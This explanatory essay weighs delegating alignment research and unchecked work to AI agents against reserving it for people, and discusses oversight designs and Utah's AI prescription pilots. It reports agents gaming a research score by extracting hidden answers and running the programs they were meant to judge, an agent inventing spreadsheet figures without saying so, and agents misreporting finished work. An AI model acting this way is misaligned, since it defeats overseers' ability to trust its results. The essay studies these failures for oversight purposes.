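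Carlsmith would study the AI doing the research as well as the research itself. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because she doubts the suspect could have invented it, though this is a weaker reason if the suspect is a genius. Similarly, evidence about how an AI behaves and what it is trying to do can give people some reason to trust work they can't fully judge. This evidence is much weaker if the AI may be scheming, and Carlsmith calls the idea of getting safety research from scheming AIs scary.

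He also concedes much to the pessimists. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine the evidence. A flaw in it could be catastrophic, whereas a failed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes time and money. He therefore still wants companies to slow the development of more capable models to give safety research time to work.

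### "Garbage in, garbage out"

Critics of such plans doubt that people could recognise good alignment research if an AI produced it. Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* attributes this worry to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk. On this view, an AI that learns from confused people will repeat their confusions in better prose. Clymer's example is a dispute between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would become powerful. In 2021, readers who had followed the dispute closely couldn't tell who was right.

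Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the answer if they can recognise good habits of inquiry. They could score how an agent responds to evidence on a question they have no strong opinion about, such as how student loans affect university enrolment. Developers could then withhold everything written after 2020 from the agent and see whether it makes the discoveries people have made since then.

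This would be a useful test, but a commenter on the post points out a weakness. An agent may be able to tell original research from an exercise that people already know how to grade, and it may behave differently in the two cases. Another commenter objects that the worrying output is work that is wrong but hard to tell from good work, which a grader checking for good habits might miss.

Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers would both use questions with known answers to develop oversight, but they differ in how much they expect success on those questions to show about the ones that matter. The Institute's researchers also think testable work is harder to separate from judgement than it looks. For example, an agent that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

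### Nine Claude agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on the kind of research that Carlsmith would automate first. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI smarter than people.

The score was performance gap recovered (PGR):

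PGR = (taught model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it learns from the true answers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a strong model taught by it that is right 70% of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. They reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

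The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was about double the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in maths but made coding results worse.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems produced a gain of only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they applied the idea poorly.

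The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries.

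The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, so some of them reran their methods with different random settings and kept the best result. This probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat, but luck can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on a maths task that the agents hadn't used to develop the method.

### What each side can claim

The experiment supports Carlsmith's first step. Agents did months of testable research in days, at a modest cost, and the researchers understood the methods in far less time than they would have taken to invent them. His second step, using such research to make conceptual work easier to judge, has not been tested.

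The Institute's side can point out that people chose a problem with an unusually clear score and knew the true answers, which helped them catch the cheating. People will have no such answers for checking a research agent's estimate of whether its successor is scheming. Someone also has to judge, without help from a PGR of 0.97, whether an experiment with two small models that predict chat preferences is evidence about people supervising a superhuman AI.

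Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful human role in the experiment, but people also built the score and policed it. Setting directions may be the easier role to give up, judging by an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Agents that started from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own.

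The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, even on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen. For seven of the faults, they also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per fault, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and none of the reported results came from those methods.

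Chen and colleagues also came closer to the case that worries the Institute. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working to raise Opus's score on that same audit. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive further training.

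Chen and colleagues answer Bowkis and colleagues directly, arguing that this research is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a fix works. That is a fair reply for faults that people already know how to measure, but as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought to measure. They also published the study under a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better.

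### Which tasks to reserve, and for how long

Neither side names a date for handing over the harder work, but their arguments imply different conditions.

| Research task | On the Institute's argument | On Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, running experiments, improving a known score | Delegate now, but watch for hidden judgement calls | Delegate as soon as agents are good enough |
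| Choosing what to measure | Reserve until agents have shown that they do it reliably | Delegate step by step where experiments can test the choice |
| Conceptual research | Reserve until people can judge the results or predict how training carries over | Reserve at first, then delegate as tested oversight methods improve |
| The final safety estimate | Reserve until a method can also handle related evidence | Keep people involved, possibly even after AI matches the best human researchers |

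The Institute's argument implies that greater ability alone isn't enough to stop reserving a task for humans, because a more capable agent may produce work that is harder to judge. Carlsmith would probably delegate conceptual work sooner. He distinguishes having an AI that matches the best human researchers from a full "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Before a hand-off, agents could run the whole research process while people watched and stepped in when they saw a problem.

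The experiments justify delegating the tasks in the first row now, as long as people keep some tests out of the agents' reach and inspect the agents' methods as well as their scores. The experiments don't directly support delegating the tasks in the last row, because no agent in either study had to estimate whether a new model was safe to release.

Choosing what to measure is the task companies are most likely to hand to AI agents too early, because it looks like routine technical work. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty and other agents spend a year improving models against it, every result from that year has the same flaw. People should therefore remain responsible for approving the measures even after they stop proposing the research.

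## Whether humans do better when nobody checks them

When nobody can check a task, giving it to a person looks like the cautious choice. People rarely spell out the argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. A mistake that no check catches persists, and the worker may repeat it.
2. An agent's record on tasks that people can check doesn't show how often it errs on tasks they can't.
3. On those tasks a human errs less often, or in less harmful ways.
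4. Therefore a human should do them.

The first two premises are largely true of both agents and people. The argument therefore depends on the claim that humans err less, or less harmfully, and there is surprisingly little evidence for that.

### People repeat their mistakes too

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. He was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

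Many copies of an agent can repeat a mistake in far more cases than one doctor can. People are also less consistent than software, so a person who gets one case wrong may get the next similar case right. Both are reasons to fear an agent's worst mistakes more than a person's, but they don't show that a person would do less harm in total.

### What a good record shows

An agent can be excellent at the checkable part of a job and much worse at the rest. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for an average of less than $3 each.

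Yet Chandra and colleagues don't think agents can do physics research on their own, because someone first has to choose a question worth asking. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They didn't measure this, but *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) provides some support. GPT-based agents in that study made considerably less progress on several open problems in physics than they did in mathematics.

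OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

But people's skills don't carry over reliably either. An auditor who is expert at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. So a company that dismisses an agent's record because it comes from checkable tasks can't justify trusting an employee based on the same kind of record.

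If an agent does better than an employee on every related task with a known answer, it will probably also do better on a task where no check would catch a mistake, unless there is a particular reason to expect otherwise. One reason can be the agent's training. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, so an agent's unchecked work may be worse than its checked work suggests. Employees also learn to please their supervisors, but they aren't trained on millions of graded attempts.

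### When experts can trust their judgement

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and carried it out successfully. Other researchers in his tradition had studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed the assessments were almost worthless.

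After several years of discussion, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert observes reliably indicates what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read it correctly. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied expert forecasters in this field for some fifteen years and found that their forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

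In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions that can be specified.

The argument for reserving unchecked tasks for humans has a serious problem, because the feedback a person needs to become good at a task is often the same information a check would need. An earlier review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, court judges and people who select staff. Recruiters and bail judges find it especially hard to learn because they see outcomes only for the people they hire or release.

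However, feedback that comes too late to serve as a check can still help a person learn. If a hospital tells a radiologist about a cancer she missed and shows her the old image, she may catch the next one. How much a person can learn therefore depends on why nobody catches the mistakes in time.

| Why nobody catches the mistake in time | What a person can still learn |
|---|---|
| The truth arrives late | A good deal, if someone reports the outcome back to her |
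| The truth appears for only one of the choices | How to avoid one kind of mistake, such as hiring a weak candidate, but not the other |
| Nobody agrees on the standard | How to agree with her colleagues |
| The test would do the harm | Whatever simulations and milder cases can teach |
| The check costs too much | A good deal, if someone pays to check a sample |

The case for reserving a task for humans is weakest when people don't agree on what counts as doing it well, yet these are often the tasks people most firmly reserve. For example, a committee that has judged the quality of research proposals for twenty years may have learned only what its own members like.

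Experts can't tell by introspection whether they have this problem. According to Kahneman and Klein, a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that isn't, and a person's confidence depends more on whether the evidence is consistent than on whether it is good. Klein adds, however, that experts in fields with clear feedback, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to know the limits of their competence and resist requests to go beyond them. This counts in favour of people, because a worker who stops at an unfamiliar case does less harm than one who guesses.

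The simple rule may gradually make people worse at the tasks it reserves for them. It gives agents all the tasks with a good check, which also provide the best feedback, and leaves people with the rest. Toma and Yusupov (2026) warn in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that automating routine cases will leave doctors with only the hardest ones while their expertise declines. Physics has already lost some practice problems. Chandra and colleagues think some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but no longer do if the aim is a new result.

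### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with simple formulas long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as how students would do in their courses or whether offenders would commit another crime. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

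In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review, mostly of studies in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63 of 136 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas won by a wide margin at tasks that included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts and job turnover. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* likewise concludes that the formula is almost always at least as good.

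Kahneman and Klein don't take this to mean that clinicians are inept. In most of the tasks, the outcomes were hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too. But a formula can use weak signs that a person would overlook, and it gives them the same weight every time, while people reach different conclusions about the same case on different days.

One experiment showed how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then worked out a formula that imitated her judgements, based on how much weight she seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

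Goldberg built the imitations without using the right diagnoses, which he needed only to show that the imitations were better. So this method may be useful even where nobody knows the right answer. A firm that can't tell which of its recruiters' rejections are mistakes could still make the recruiters more consistent, which would probably make them more accurate. It wouldn't correct a false belief that they all share, because a formula that imitated them would repeat the error.

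These results weaken the claim that humans err less, but they don't settle it for agents. All 136 comparisons needed a known outcome to score both sides, so none was about a task that nobody can ever check. Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that aren't likely to change. A language model can give an opinion without any of these and may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so it doesn't automatically have the advantages of a formula.

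### Doctors against language models

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between people and language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023 on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Other doctors scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing who had written each answer. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

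The researchers had carefully worked out how to phrase the request to GPT-4, while the doctors had to do that themselves. Doctors had also prepared and summarised the cases, so the trial did not test the skill of getting the relevant facts from a patient. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

Later trials found better ways to combine doctors and AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to care for patients in five cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors used a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them, and got its opinion either before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials, reports that doctors did better with AI in each, though the decisions about care took longer. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

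*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests why. It reports that doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases, a model is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who is right at first | Share of cases | How often the doctor's final answer is right | Contribution |
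|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Only the doctor | 7.5% | 64.6% | 4.8% |
| Only the model | 22.5% | 64.3% | 14.5% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

With the model's help, the doctor is right in about 87% of cases, much better than she does alone but slightly worse than the model alone. She would beat the model if she knew which of its answers to reject. Supporting citations made the doctors in the study more likely to accept right answers, but also much more likely to accept wrong ones.

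Newer models seem to have kept their lead. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the tests and first treatments that doctors and AI systems chose in about 150 primary care cases. Doctors scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of tests and 61.2 for treatment, while Claude Opus scored 90.3 for tests and 86.6 for treatment. This is also evidence about whether people err in less harmful ways, because raters judged the doctors' decisions poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases and Opus's in 4.7%. Written cases may favour a model that lists every sensible step over a doctor used to writing brief notes, but that probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

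Toma and Yusupov argue that a model learns from a population and can't provide the certainty a decision about one patient needs, so the doctor has to use clinical judgement. Their example is software that detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the software will flag 95 of them along with 90 patients who don't have it, and the doctor can't tell from the flag alone which group her patient belongs to.

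The doctor may have information the software lacks, such as that the patient has just inhaled a lot of dust, and she should certainly use it. But she learned what dust does from other patients, so she too is applying general experience to one person. Only a test can show whether the extra information improves her decision, and the clinicians in Meehl's review had extra information too. Toma and Yusupov's argument is stronger for patients with rare or unusual conditions, since a model's training data may include few like them. A doctor may have seen none, but she is more likely to notice that something doesn't fit.

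### Invented bills and a wrong answer key

Outside medicine, one of the better results for people comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers hired 48 qualified people and had four AI agents do the same 16 tasks, which included analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the people's. They did especially badly on what the researchers call less programmable work, which depends on seeing things and has no reliable solution in code. But the agents were about 88% faster, and the two whose costs the researchers could estimate were at least 90% cheaper.

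Those agents ran on models that are now far out of date, so the gap is weak evidence about today's agents. How they failed matters more. One agent couldn't read photographed bills, so it entered plausible made-up amounts in a spreadsheet without saying so. A person in the same position would be more likely to leave the amounts blank or ask for help. If nobody checks the spreadsheet, a blank is much less harmful than an invented number, because everyone can see that something is missing. Newer models may read the bills easily, but some still report work as finished when it isn't.

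This is the best evidence that people make less harmful mistakes. But it comes from tasks that a program could score, even the less programmable ones, and it concerns a fault that developers can measure and try to fix.

The physics test by Chandra and colleagues points the other way. They initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong than in the final count. When the experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors in them, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. The experts were working in their own fields, often on variations of calculations they had already published. Their mistakes came to light only because Astra's answers differed from theirs.

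The experts may have taken less care than they would with a publication, and "several" out of 50 is too vague to give an error rate. Astra and the expert could also have made the same mistake on some problems, and nobody would have noticed. But wrong answer keys are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that experts reviewing six physics benchmarks traced 63% of the error cases they examined to faults in the benchmarks.

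People who work without a check can make a fair number of mistakes even in their own specialty. No experiment can settle whether they make fewer than an agent on tasks with no answer key, because neither could be scored. A company has to judge from the most similar tasks that do have answers, and the agent now does better on many of those.

### When both err equally often

There may be reasons other than accuracy to prefer a human. Suppose a city has to decide which families qualify for emergency housing. An expensive study has shown that its caseworkers and an AI agent each wrongly refuse 4% of eligible families. The two cost the same, their other mistakes are equally common and harmful, and the city can't afford to check either of them again. Based on expected loss alone, the city has no reason to prefer one over the other.

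Many people would still want the caseworker, because someone should answer for the decision. If a caseworker refuses a family, the city knows who did it, can ask her why and can dismiss her if she was careless. Sánchez writes that in medicine, one licensed person is responsible for a doctor's own judgement, while the developer, the hospital and the user share responsibility for software's advice.

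However, nobody asks a caseworker to answer for a mistake that never comes to light. Knowing she might have to justify herself may make her more careful, but the 4% already includes the effect of that care, so it would be wrong to count it twice. A city can also make a named official answer for the agent, and this could be the person who chose it. That official has more power to fix the agent's mistakes than a caseworker has to fix the city's rules.

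People also want to be able to contest decisions that affect them. If a caseworker refused a family because she counted a car they sold last year, they could tell her, and she could change her mind. That is valuable, but an objection that can correct a mistake is a check. The city can also let families appeal the agent's decisions, and without any appeal, they can't contest a caseworker's refusal either.

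The family can't challenge a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Both language models and people may give a wrong account of their reasons. The nurses who could recognise infected newborns could not at first describe how they did it, and researchers had to take them through particular cases to find out. Whether a caseworker or an agent decides, the city would do better to publish the rules and show each family which facts the decision relied on.

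The strongest of these reasons is that different people make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 eligible families apply, and 400 of them will be wrongly refused whoever decides. If they can't apply again, the result is the same whoever decides. But suppose they can all apply again, and a different caseworker handles the second application.

| Who decides the second application | Eligible families still refused |
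|---|---|
| The same agent, which gives the same answer | 400 |
| A caseworker who repeats half of her colleague's mistakes | 200 |
| A caseworker whose mistakes are independent of her colleague's | 16 |

The agent's mistakes may also all affect one kind of family, such as those with irregular incomes, and every office would then refuse them every time. When caseworkers disagree about similar families, somebody may notice that something is wrong, but a consistent mistake would not produce such disagreement. Caseworkers have less of this advantage if they all had the same training. The city could also get part of it by using a different agent for second applications, though leading models also share many mistakes.

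### Decisions that only people can make

Some decisions are right partly because of who makes them. Even if an agent could predict perfectly how a town would vote on a new road, the town should still hold the vote, because the vote settles the question rather than estimating an answer that already exists. Similarly, when a patient has to choose between a longer life and less pain, nobody else has the authority to decide unless she gives it to them. She isn't trying to guess what a better-informed person would choose for her.

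Other cases are more disputed. Many people think only a human judge should be able to send someone to prison, even if an agent would make fewer mistakes about guilt. They might say a community owes any member it punishes a judgement by other members. Someone who cares most about wrongful convictions could reply that an innocent defendant would rather have the more accurate judge. Comparing error rates won't settle this, because a society still has to decide how many extra wrongful convictions it would accept to keep human judges.

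This kind of reason doesn't support the simple rule, though, because it applies whether or not the work can be checked. The town should hold its vote even if it could check the agent's prediction perfectly. Most unchecked work also doesn't involve this kind of authority. Nobody has a right to have a person read their company's contracts or search an X-ray for a fracture. Where authority does matter, it usually covers only part of the work, so an agent could estimate the road's cost and traffic before the town votes.

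### A person who only takes the blame

A city may keep a human in name without getting any of these benefits. Suppose the agent decides all the housing applications and one caseworker signs them. She gets 200 in an eight-hour day, so she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can't interview the family, and her manager asks for an explanation whenever she disagrees with the agent. Over a year, she overturns almost none of its decisions. When a newspaper reports that a family with a sick baby was wrongly refused, the city points out that she signed the form.

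Researchers sometimes call such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Her signature protects the officials who bought the agent and set her workload, although they are the ones who could have prevented the mistake. The signature may also do harm before anything goes wrong, because families and officials will believe a person has considered each case. The city would be more honest if it admitted that the agent makes the decisions and named a senior official to answer for them.

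This reply doesn't refute the case for accountability, but it does mean that a signature alone doesn't show that a person can fairly answer for a decision. She also needs enough time and information to form her own view, and must be able to refuse without being punished. If the caseworker had 20 families a day and were free to call them, she could answer for her decisions, and she would probably catch some of the agent's mistakes too.

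## Ways to reserve a task, and when to release it

A city can reserve a decision for a human who doesn't really make it, like the caseworker who signs 200 forms a day. Whether the human really decides depends on the work they do, and there are five common ways to arrange that work.

| Form | What the human can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| She does the whole task | The agent makes no mistakes because it does no work, but nobody checks hers | She errs as often as the agent would, or quietly uses one |
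| She decides after AI advice | Advice that conflicts with what she can see for herself | She adopts the advice, or treats the lack of a warning as an all-clear |
| She approves each action | A plainly harmful step, before it happens | The requests come so often that she stops reading them |
| She audits a sample | Frequent mistakes, and roughly how frequent they are | Rare mistakes fall outside the sample, and others do harm first |
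| She sets the standard and accepts the result | A result that visibly falls short | The standard leaves something out, or the agent does damage along the way |

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and a fraudster emails it to say that one supplier has a new bank account. A bookkeeper who makes all the payments herself might believe the same email. If she decides after reading the agent's advice, she sees a recommendation to pay the usual amount to the usual name. If she approves each payment, she can stop one for $90,000 that should have been $9,000, but the fraudulent payment looks normal. An audit at the end of the month may expose the fraud in time to stop the next payment, but not this one. If she only checks that the agent paid every invoice on time, she'll learn about the fraud when the real supplier complains.

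Calling the supplier's old number would catch the fraud under almost any of these arrangements, because the fraudster doesn't control that number. The arrangement determines when the bookkeeper looks at a payment, but she also needs something to compare it with.

Reserving only the acceptance of the result saves the most time, but it depends heavily on the user noticing when something went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as agents exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did, and then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measured catch rates, and users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who hadn't. Still, they are a good reason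 not to rely on acceptance alone when an agent can do serious damage while producing a result that looks good.

### Why approval decays

Having a person approve every action an agent takes tends to work less well over time, even though it looks like the safest way to use one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons. One is approval fatigue, where people who have to approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent running stop paying attention to what they approve.

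Automation can also erode people's skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare case it can't handle. A bookkeeper who has only clicked "approve" for two years may no longer recognize an odd invoice.

The third reason is that developers may treat approval as a sign of success and train on it. A system can then learn to produce confident, simplified plans that a tired person will approve without checking carefully, even if nobody intended this.

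Approval fatigue is the best supported of the three, though much of the evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test it.

A company can look for signs that human review is decaying. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them gives more direct evidence. If a reviewer misses one, the company can give her a break, other work or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might then put their effort into spotting the planted errors.

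They also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that nobody review output if they benefit from its approval. They think no single remedy is enough.

### Making a check cheaper than a blind yes

In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people engaged more with a task when checking the AI was easier or the stakes were higher. Jarmak (2026) draws on these experiments in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* to argue that systems should be designed so that verifying is easier for the reviewer than accepting uncritically.

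Approving a payment without checking it takes only one click, but a company can make checking easier and blind approval harder. It can show the bookkeeper the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side, and it can replace the question "Have you reviewed this payment?" with "Who at the supplier confirmed the new account?" She could still make up a name, but that is a much bigger step than ticking a box.

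Jarmak also describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Making people think for themselves at the moment of decision reduced their overreliance on AI but didn't eliminate it, and mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction will tend to pick a bad one.

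People dislike this friction, so it makes sense to save it for the cases that need it. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 200 payments a day and has time to check 20 properly and glance at the rest. A proper check catches 80% of wrong payments, and a glance catches 10%. If she picks the 20 at random, she catches 17% of the wrong payments. If she instead checks the 20 that software flags as oddest, and those include half of the wrong payments, she catches 45% with the same effort.

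In a study of AI monitors that Jarmak cites, sending people only the flagged cases raised detection by about 15% compared with having them review everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The study used staged misbehaviour, so the gain in ordinary work could be quite different. Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, which is more than most review teams could handle. As with the contracts that an agent cleared, someone also has to check a sample of the unflagged cases.

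The approval step must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's actions until a human approved them, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts carried on when a required component was missing. The easiest test is to reject an action and see whether it still happens.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, biometric identification and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

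This list is sensible, and it goes further than the FDA's guidance by treating automation bias as a concern even when nobody is in a hurry. But Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules give little guidance on whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is the most important part of this requirement, because a second officer who just follows the first won't catch the first's mistakes. Even then, a close lookalike may fool them both.

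EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These are among the technology's main uses, so the exception could matter a great deal.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

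### Releasing a task in stages

A company can start with a strict form of reservation and loosen it as evidence comes in. Jarmak recommends doing this for one type of action at a time, because hundreds of successful restarts of a computer service don't show that an agent can safely change the company's passwords.

The record should also include the corrections people made. If a reviewer approves every database query but has to fix half of them first, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent isn't ready. A new model or new instructions can make the old record out of date. For rare and severe failures, even a clean record may never be long enough to justify releasing the task.

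Utah is trying staged release with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases.

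For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample.

Published accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. According to the company, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, reviews take place at least weekly in the second stage, and later reviews cover a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the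 state.

Acne is a good place to start because a patient will usually notice if a cream irritates her skin, and she can stop using it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has been more contentious. It has a longer review schedule, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying in the Utah Department of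 Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals without that oversight.

### What Utah's schedule would miss

The acne schedule should catch common and obvious mistakes, but several other kinds could get through.

Rare harms are the clearest example. If 500 patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 500. The pilot would then move on to sampling before anyone had discovered the problem.

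The schedule would also miss mistakes that the physicians share with the system. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne. If the system misdiagnoses it and the reviewing physician sees only the same face scan and questionnaire, she may make the same mistake, and the pilot will record it as agreement. The same can happen if a patient forgets to mention a medicine she takes. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own are also more likely to agree with it.

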